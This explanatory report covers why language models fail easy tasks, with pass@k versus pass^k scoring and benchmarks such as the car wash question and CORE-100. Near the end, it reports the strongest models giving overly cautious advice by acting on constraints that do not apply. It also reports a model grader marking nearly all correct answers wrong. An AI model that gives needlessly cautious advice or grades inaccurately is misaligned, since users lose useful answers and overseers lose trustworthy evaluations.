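# Why language models fail simple tasks when users leave out domain knowledge, and what this implies

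## What uneven performance means and how it is measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them. Their performance is uneven, in that they do well on some tasks that people find very hard and fail at others that people find easy. They also tend to do better when the user knows the subject and says what matters, so some failures may result from what people ask.

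Two publications from one week in November 2026 show how uneven the performance of language models is. On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point of a network. For decades nobody knew whether a method that makes no random choices could find one in time proportional to the size of the network, though the best earlier method came very close, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three wrote that "the main ideas" were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The next day Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of questions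 that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, and models from several companies get it wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score of the 18 models but still missed about 2% of the questions on a single try, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

### How a language model is made and used

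A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion of them. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how such a network is trained. The network receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then compares the prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. This is called "next-token prediction" because in practice the network predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After training on enough web pages, books and transcripts, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

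Companies train the network further because a plausible continuation is not necessarily a useful answer. In training with human feedback, workers choose the best of several responses to the same request, and the model learns to produce more responses like it. Another method, called reinforcement learning, uses tasks that a computer can check. The model works through thousands of mathematics problems, for example, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, observes that this works well for mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong and code can be tested, but less well for creative writing or philosophy.

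A person uses the finished model by typing a prompt, which is a question or an instruction. The prompt is only part of the context, which also includes standing instructions, files and earlier turns of the conversation. The model has only this context and its weights to answer from. If the context doesn't mention who is asking, where they work or what they tried yesterday, the model can at best infer it.

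A reasoning model is a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, such as tools to search the web or run code. The same model can fail in a bare chat window and succeed in a good harness, so a score often reflects both the model and the harness. Kelly and colleagues used no harness and asked every question in a single turn to measure the model alone.

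### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) coined the term "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a report on an experiment with management consultants. The frontier is an irregular boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that look about as difficult but are beyond its abilities. The later version, published in the journal *Organization Science*, defines the frontier by AI's effect on people's work, which improves on some tasks and worsens on others, even within one workflow. So the term originally described the performance of a person working with a model.

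"Jagged intelligence" describes the model by itself. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used the phrase in a social media post on 25 July 2024. O'Toole (2026) reconstructed the exchange that followed in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied to the post three minutes later with a link to the paper, and Karpathy answered that maybe he had come across the phrase before. Karpathy's examples in *Jagged Intelligence* come from the models of that summer. They could solve complex mathematics problems, yet one gave the wrong answer when asked which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. They could identify thousands of kinds of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. GPT-4o counted two letters "r" in "barrier", which has three.

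These examples are dated, since many of the weaknesses that people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had gone by April 2026, according to Metz. Karpathy's more general point has held up better. He wrote that in people, knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Exams depend on this correlation. An examiner who watches a candidate solve a differential equation does not then check that the candidate can count mugs. Nobody can safely skip that check with a language model, so a test built for people may predict little about a model that passes it.

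Researchers disagree about whether the unevenness is fundamental. Karpathy thought in 2024 that the issues were "not fundamental". He attributed much of the problem to a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", and expected better methods for the later stages of training to help. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, sounded more pessimistic in late 2025. The Yale Review quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing".

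Researchers noticed long before language models that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined seeing and walking over millions of years, so people do both without noticing the work, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like effort. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, remarked that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". On this account, how easy a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

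Moravec's paradox fits the present pattern only in part. Most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues recorded were in visual perception, as Moravec would have expected. But the paradox doesn't explain why language models make mistakes when comparing 9.11 with 9.9, a task evolution did not prepare people for. It also doesn't explain why models are best at fluent conversation, which children learn without apparent effort.

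### Right once and right every time

A model may answer the same question differently in two new conversations, because the software usually picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how well the model performs. Suppose the model has a chance *p* of being right on each try and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. There are two natural ways to score *k* tries.

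The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* tries is right. A single try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

The measure pass^k is the chance that all *k* tries are right:

pass^k = *p*^k

If *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 4, the chance that all four tries fail is 0.05 to the fourth power, or about 0.000006, so pass@4 is about 0.99999. The chance that all four succeed is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 0.81. The model will therefore almost always give at least one correct answer in four tries, but in almost a fifth of such batches it will also give at least one wrong answer. As *k* grows, pass@*k* approaches 1, while the chance that every try succeeds approaches 0.

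| Chance of being right on one try | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.99999 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999999 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Kelly and colleagues describe pass@k as a model's ceiling and pass^k as its floor. Which one matters depends on whether someone can spot the model's mistakes. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard ninety-nine bad proofs and keep the good one, so the ceiling matters. If a model answers customers unattended, its bad answers reach them too, which makes the floor more important. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single tries can still fail most multi-step tasks if the small risk repeats at each step. At 97% accuracy per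 step, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at the twenty-third step, assuming neither the model nor anyone else catches an error.

This difference in scoring explains part of the contrast between the spanning tree and neon sign examples. Khanna, Putterman and Song needed one good line of argument, which they could check, whereas failures lower the score on a reliability test.

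The formulas assume that tries are independent, but real tries are not when the score covers many questions. Suppose a model scores 95% on single tries at a 100-question test. If it has a 95% chance on every question, the figures above apply. If it always gets the same 95 questions right and the same five wrong, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 0.95, because extra tries change nothing. Both models have the same single-try score, but only the second is perfectly consistent. Whenever some questions are harder for the model than others, putting the average *p* into the formulas gives a pass@k that is too high and a pass^k that is too low.

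Humanity's First Exam groups its questions into families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 right answers. GPT-6.2 Astra is correct on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get credit for 0.978^16 of the families, or about 70%. Faisal reports that it got credit for 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on certain questions.

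People's errors also cluster on particular questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment on everyday reasoning in which participants saw the same questions twice. Getting a question wrong the first time raised the likelihood of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84. The language models in that study also closely resembled one another in what they got right and wrong, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can correct occasional errors, but not an error the model makes every time.

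### Three failures that look alike

Wrong answers look much the same whatever their cause, but the cause matters a great deal for explaining why user knowledge helps.

Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge or skill that a task requires. The relevant fact may be newer than its training data, or appear only in a manual that was never put online. Rewording the question will not help in these cases.

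Sometimes a model has the knowledge and does not use it. Metz reports that in 2025 Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. The models very likely had the information that a repair shop needs the car there to fix it. That requirement is a hidden constraint, a condition that determines the right answer but is not stated in the question.

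Sometimes the user leaves out something that only the user knows. For example, an accountant might ask for a table of first-quarter sales without mentioning that the firm's fiscal year starts in April. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it omits facts or requirements and so fits several different tasks. Accountants at two firms could type the same words and need different tables, so no model, however capable, could serve both with the same answer. It would have to guess, ask, or find out some other way.

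Pass scores only partly distinguish these cases. Kelly and colleagues use the gap between ceiling and floor to ask whether models lack a capability or have it but use it inconsistently, and a model that succeeds on some tries presumably has it. But "walk or drive" allows only two answers, so random guessing would reach a pass@4 of 0.94. A model can also have the relevant fact in its weights and still get a pass@4 of zero if the short distance misleads it every time. A more direct test is to ask for the fact on its own, or to add a reminder that contains nothing new to the model. If the model then answers correctly, it probably already had the knowledge.

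Domain knowledge, meaning what a person who works in a field knows about its facts, vocabulary, standards and usual mistakes, can help in all of these situations. If the model lacks a fact, the user has to supply it, attach a document that contains it, or do that part of the job by hand. If the model has the fact but overlooks it, a reminder is enough. Saying "the car has to be there too" may change the answer even though the model already knows it. An expert is more likely to foresee that kind of slip, and also more likely to recognise a wrong answer and try again, which makes a high pass@k useful in practice. If only the user has the fact, the user has to state it, and the hard part is noticing that it needs stating, since an accountant who has spent ten years at the firm may no longer think of the April start as information.

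An expert's prompt can teach the model something, remind it of something or tell it what the job is, and a good one often does several of these at once. If a specialist gets a better answer than a novice from the same model, we cannot tell from that alone which of these helped. The reason a fact is missing also depends on what the software lets the model access. If the model can open the firm's files, the accountant is no longer the only source for the start of the financial year. If it never opens the file, the fact is missing both because the accountant left it out and because the model did not look it up.

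## How often leading models fail tasks that people find easy

The neon sign question, unlike the walk-or-drive question, contains everything a person needs to answer it, so a missing fact cannot explain why models get it wrong. Questions like this measure how often models fail when the user has left nothing out.

Failure rates on easy tasks vary widely between tests. In 2026, the best model on one test of such tasks was right 97.8% of the time, while the best model on another was right 10.6% of the time. The two models were different, but researchers also picked the tasks differently, which greatly affects how to interpret the scores.

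### How Google built and scored Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google started with social media posts about elementary mistakes by newly released models. They added questions from public lists of failures and elementary-level exams to make a pilot set of 500, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or identifying colours. They then wrote new questions for each skill, so that these could not have been in the models' training data.

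A new question became the "seed" of a family only if it passed two filters. First, it had to be easy to explain, answerable with common sense or a look at the picture, and the kind of question that it would seem absurd for a leading model to get wrong. Second, five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) each answered it four times, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. The researchers ran this second check in May and June 2026, and 321 seeds passed.

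The finished exam has 136 families covering 20 of the skills. According to Faisal, each family has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. That makes 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. Google keeps 432 of them private so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families for which a model gets credit under the rule of 16 right answers. Each model answered every prompt six times, but the rule requires only four answers to each, so the score is an estimate. The usual method is to take every possible set of four answers to a prompt and find the share without a mistake. Six answers give 15 such sets, and if one answer is wrong, only five sets exclude it. By that method, a model that makes a single mistake in a family's 24 answers loses two thirds of the credit for that family.

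Models that look almost equal on single tries differ widely on the main score, family pass^4, because it is so strict. The five best of the 18 models all answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with an average of 85.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

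Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that the two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. The perception share is high partly because 58% of the prompts include an image. But only prompts with images can produce perception errors, so those prompts must account for at least 73% of all errors, which makes their error rate at least about twice that of the text-only prompts.

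### Why the scores are not ordinary error rates

These results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2% of easy questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues threw out every candidate seed that all five panel models answered correctly on all four tries. To work out an error rate on ordinary easy questions from the exam's scores, one would need to know how many candidates they threw out, and the candidates would have to resemble what people normally ask. These candidates didn't, since the project began with mistakes that had gone viral.

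The filter could also have let through a fair number of questions that models nearly always get right. If each panel model had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers would still be about 18%. The panel consisted of models from before the summer and did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the researchers did not select questions based on these two models' errors. A panel model would be at a disadvantage on the exam because its own errors could have affected the selection.

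At least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final exam correctly, and Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher than that on single attempts. The raters' average isn't comparable to the family pass^4 scores, which require 16 correct answers in a row. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and the errors were independent, they would pass only about 21% of families. The true figure for people would probably be higher, because their errors cluster too.

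The exam is good evidence that the best models of November 2026 still fail some elementary questions, mostly visual ones, but it does little to show that people answer the same questions more reliably.

### Pictures that need more than one look

People's lead over models is much clearer on ActiveVision, a test introduced in *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026). People move their eyes over a picture repeatedly, and what they have just seen determines where they look next. A language model that accepts images usually converts the picture once into a fixed sequence of tokens. The model could still return to different parts of that sequence while it reasons, and ActiveVision was designed to test whether it does.

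The benchmark has 17 tasks of three kinds. In scanning tasks, the model must find and count many scattered things, such as separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo. In tracing tasks, it must follow a line, such as a rope through all its crossings, and list the labels along the way. In comparison tasks, it must match shapes or spot differences between two panels. A program first draws random shapes in random positions, so the right answer is known exactly. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene, for example by turning tangled loops into ropes on driftwood. The random shapes are meant to prevent a model from solving the tasks by putting the picture into words and reasoning from that description.

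In July 2026, three people solved an average of 96.1% of the 85 items, taking about half a minute per item. The best of six models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved nine items (10.6%) and failed every item on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three items. GPT-5.5 solved two with reasoning switched off, and also two when the researchers left out the image. Each item counts for more than a percentage point, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the people is far too large to be chance.

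In the counting tasks, the models counted too few things and missed a larger share as the scene got more crowded. On three of the tracing tasks, they usually lost the path within the first step or two, and in 18 complete runs of the test, no model listed a single path correctly from start to finish.

Two of the comparison tasks resemble the everyday chore of checking two lists against each other. Each shows two panels with numbered parts, and the model has to name the parts that differ. Every run missed at least 73% of the real differences. GPT-5.5 at medium effort and above missed all of them, because it answered "none" on nearly every item. These tasks use pictures, whereas a model receives the exact characters when a user pastes two lists as text, so the 73% figure can't be assumed to apply to pasted lists.

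More reasoning did little. GPT-5.5's cost per item rose almost a hundredfold from the lowest setting to the highest, for a gain of seven items. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 gained nothing. Tools helped more. When the researchers put three of the models in harnesses that let them write and run their own image-analysis code, the scores rose considerably, though not on everything:

| | All tasks, no tools (of 85) | All tasks, with tools (of 85) | Tracing, no tools (of 25) | Tracing, with tools (of 25) |
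|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 43 | 0 | 10 |
| Three people, average | 81.7 | – | 25 | – |

Code works well on shapes that a program can crop and measure, but badly on shadows and rough textures, where the model has to notice that the program has made an error. In one maze, the program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a path straight through it. Claude accepted the path, although the error was obvious from the picture.

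A knowledgeable user can't do much about this kind of failure by adding context, because the decisive details are hard to describe briefly, and a user who described them completely would already have done the task. The user can still look at the path and see that it crosses a hedge.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks that can't be solved with a single look, so the 10.6% figure, like the scores on Google's exam, doesn't show how often models fail at ordinary tasks. Their pictures are synthetic, but people's scores suggest that converting them to realistic scenes didn't change the right answers. The figures also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which may not do as badly.

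### Word problems with the numbers changed

Failures on plain text are easier to investigate because a researcher can change one detail and keep everything else fixed. Researchers at Apple did this in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates made from grade-school math problems. Models of that time scored lower when only the numbers changed, which should make no difference to anyone who understands the problem.

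Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a much simpler problem. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

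OpenAI's June 2023 GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version of the task and almost never on another. On each version, it was about as accurate when the prompt told it to think carefully as when the prompt told it to give only the number.

The researchers then tested whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the first sentence about Alice but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, *M* + 1, and also requires the model to count Alice among the girls. The models solved all of these, regardless of the numbers used. They could read the sentence, keep track of the family and add one, but they did not reliably do so when asked how many sisters Alice's brother has.

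Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 did clearly better, but their results still varied between versions of the problem. All of these models are now old, so the study doesn't show how often a model of late 2026 gets the sibling question wrong. Rerunning it with the original wording wouldn't settle this either, because the puzzle is now well known and a model may answer correctly only because it saw the puzzle in training. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already seen the older versions in training. When they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on such problems, it went from scoring zero to scoring well.

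The method carries over to current models, and Google's families of four use a version of it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two properties that such tests measure. Sampling stability is how little a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and perturbation stability is how little they vary when irrelevant details change. On the questions about Alice's family, GPT-4 had high sampling stability but very low perturbation stability.

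Changing a question's wording has a similar effect to changing its numbers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but in the worst cases the answers to more than 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. This is possible because the switches cancel out. For example, if paraphrasing corrects ten answers in a hundred and makes ten others wrong, a fifth of the answers have switched but the score is the same.

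*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the effect of rewording a question with the randomness that makes a model answer the same prompt differently twice. It used seven wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, changing the wording altered correctness more often than asking again did. On one test of common misconceptions, answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B disagreed in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. The four models tested were small or old, so the size of the effect may well differ in current ones.

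Two people can ask a model the same question in different words and get different answers, even when both give it the same information. If an expert gets better answers than a novice on a handful of prompts, that is therefore only weak evidence that the expert's knowledge was the reason.

### Written restrictions and everyday judgment

People also complain that models ignore simple written restrictions, such as an instruction to leave something out. Thirteen families in Google's exam, with 52 prompts, cover strict prohibitions and formatting rules that go against what the model would naturally write. All non-visual failures account for only 27% of the exam's wrong answers, so these prompts can't be responsible for most of them. Ordinary formatting requests seem to cause little trouble even for old models. Every model that Nezhurina and colleagues tested could put its final answer after a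 fixed label, as the prompt required, including models that got the number of sisters wrong.

Everyday judgment is harder to score because many questions about it have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how closely models agree with people. It tests 50 models from April 2024 to April 2026 on 258 commonsense reasoning experiments that psychologists had run on human participants. Its measure, R², is the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's. It ranges from 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1, when they rise and fall together perfectly.

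The best model scored 0.59 on text experiments, while two halves of the human participants scored 0.93 against each other. Scores were almost the same for images (0.58) and lower for video (0.43). Newer and larger models came closer to people, but they improved more slowly than on mathematics and coding tests.

A model can have a low R² without being wrong, because one that judged blame more carefully than most people would also score badly. But agreement with people matters whenever a user leaves out something obvious and relies on the model to fill it in as another person would. On this evidence, models do that only moderately well.

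### Inability or inconsistency

The gap between ceiling and floor on Google's exam strongly suggests that the models are inconsistent. The five best models scored 100% on family pass@4, the exam's measure of the ceiling. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top twelve scored between 99.3% and 100%. Even the model with the lowest floor, 18.6%, had a ceiling of at least 98.5%.

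But this doesn't explain why a model is inconsistent. A model that counts the mugs in a picture with some random error, and gets the right number half the time, has a high ceiling and a low floor. So does a model that counts accurately but often doesn't check which mugs are steaming. A reminder might help the second model, but it would not help the first, which cannot make out the mugs.

Extra reasoning helps distinguish ability that a model did not use from ability that it lacks. On Google's exam, more reasoning improved results on text and symbolic tasks far more than on visual ones. If a model corrects itself after more steps on the same question, it presumably had the ability to answer from the start. Many of the text failures therefore look like unused ability, while many of the visual failures look like limits on what the model can get out of an image. The ActiveVision results fit this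 reading. Increasing the cost nearly a hundredfold improved GPT-5.5's results very little, and on three of the tracing tasks the models did not list a single path correctly in 18 runs. This looks much more like inability than inconsistency, at least for July's models.

How often a model fails also depends on what counts as one task. Sixty trials of a single version of the sibling problem would have suggested either that GPT-4 could not solve such problems or that it had mastered them, depending on whether they used its worst or best version. It took the variations and control questions to show that GPT-4 had the necessary skills but applied them erratically.

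These tests all use single questions, but agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, have the same problem. In Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, every model shows a substantial gap between the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the share it solves in all k attempts (pass^k). From one run to the next, the agents tend to choose similar kinds of action but take them in a different order, and the amount of computing they use varies widely.

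## The car wash question and conditions that nobody states

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that the car needed a wash and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

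Weeraman's repair shop question from 2025 has the same hidden constraint, but the car wash version spread much further, and several researchers built experiments around it. They investigated why models so often answer it incorrectly and whether giving them more information corrects the answer.

### How 53 models and 10,000 people answered

Within days, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported results from Opper, a company whose software gives customers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Asked once, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33, including GPT-5.2, never did. The other 15 gave both answers. GPT-5, for example, was right seven times out of ten.

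General ability doesn't explain this list very well. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, beat the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times out of ten.

Nearly all the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten repeats, it gave much the same reasoning but recommended walking.

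The survey firm Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. People did better than most of the models, but more than a quarter still chose the wrong option.

### What happens as the distance grows

Most of the wrong answers mention the distance, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore changed the distance and measured the effect. They used seven open-weight models, whose weights are public, so a researcher can read the exact probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. They ended each prompt with "Final:" and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

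*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

Positive scores favour walking and negative scores favour driving. A score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, and their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash, using 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked the same models about going out for coffee at the same distances. Distance should decide the coffee question but make no difference to the car wash question, because the car has to be at the car wash. If the hidden constraint determined the models' choice, the car wash score would stay below zero and would not change with distance.

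No model produced a flat line. The car wash score fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as the coffee score (the correlation between the two was 0.80 or higher in every model). The car wash curve was just lower, by a roughly constant amount δ:

*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ

The need to have the car there pushes every model towards driving, by between 2.0 and 10.1 points on average. But this effect is added to a preference for walking short distances, and when that preference is strong enough, the model still recommends walking. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by 8.4 points for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It first favoured driving at five kilometres for the coffee shop and two for the car wash, so it still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

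GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the only one of the seven that favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Yet the constraint moved its score by only 2.5 points on average, less than the 2.9 points for Qwen3-32B, which got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was right because it had little preference for walking to begin with, scoring only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. Someone who saw only its car wash answers would probably conclude that it had understood the constraint better than the others.

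These scores capture a model's immediate preference, since it could not write out any reasoning. The format evidently matters, because in Wunderlich's ten runs, where GPT-OSS-120B also had to give a reason, it chose to drive only once. A strong cue also doesn't always determine a model's choice. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job, five of six models chose correctly at every price.

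### Which conditions models miss

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as walking when the destination is close. The benchmark has 500 prompts, and 142 of them combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with a hidden constraint that makes the tempting answer wrong. The constraints fall into five families. Averaged over 14 models, the results were:

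| Family | Example of the unstated condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop has to be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa home | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

The models met most of these conditions without help, except for presence, which was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 answered 60.6% of the presence prompts correctly, compared with 99.4% of the capability prompts. Weaker cues also led to better answers, with average accuracy rising from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one on 19 scenarios that came in three versions.

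In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) found a similar weakness with other objects. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and another asks whether to walk or sail to a dock that will repair the user's boat. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on the five questions in this category, which tied for the hardest of 20. GPT-4o got none right. With so few questions, the exact figure means little, but the results suggest that the weakness isn't limited to car washes.

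### Why a right answer can mislead

Suppose someone wants to go to the same car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is now the sensible choice. A model that recommended driving because the car had to be there should change its answer, but one that treats driving as the safe reply to any walk-or-drive question will recommend driving again. Both models were right about washing the car, so a test with only the car-washing question can't distinguish them.

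Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to separate the two. It has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit. One edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five people judging each version agreed on the best action, and that action differed between the versions. In July 2026, ten models answered every version seven times by choosing between two labelled options.

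For each model, *p*A is the share of answers that respect the condition when it applies (by driving to wash the car, say). The share that choose the same action after the edit has removed the condition is *p*R. A good model has a high *p*A and a low *p*R. The difference between them is its selectivity, which measures how far its choice changes when the hidden constraint is removed:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

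A model that always drives has *p*A = 1 and *p*R = 1, so its selectivity is 0. Selectivity can also be converted into an accuracy. The model is right with probability *p*A on the first version and 1 − *p*R on the second, and the average of the two is the balanced accuracy:

(*p*A + 1 − *p*R) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

GPT-5.4 had a *p*A of 0.92 and a *p*R of 0.31, which gives a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 0.805. The human raters had a *p*A of 0.965 and a *p*R of 0.098, which gives a selectivity of 0.867 and a balanced accuracy of 0.93. GPT-5.4 was about five points behind the raters when the condition applied and about 13 points behind across both versions.

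| | *p*A | *p*R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| A model that always picks the cautious option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

All ten models acted on a condition that didn't apply more often than they missed one that did, so the usual test overstates how well they all do. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it came fourth on balanced accuracy. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters, and the difference was less than the margin of error. The raters' score is also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues dropped scenarios on which the raters disagreed.

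The car wash failure still occurred in July, but it had become concentrated in some models. All of GPT-5.4's misses were in the 16 presence scenarios, where it made the right choice only 47% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of those scenarios right when the condition applied. The strongest models now more often made the opposite error, which in practice means giving overly cautious advice, such as telling someone to take the van for just a lamp.

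These tests need careful grading. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade some of the answers and told it which constraint the scenario was about. When the edit had removed that constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Whether the knowledge was there all along

A model that misses the unstated condition in the car wash question probably still knows that the car has to be there. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was on foot. With no other instructions, the model corrected itself in 95% of those conversations. The follow-up question added no new facts, though it strongly hinted that the first answer was wrong.

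*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea more broadly with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests and selected the ones that made a strong model fail, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

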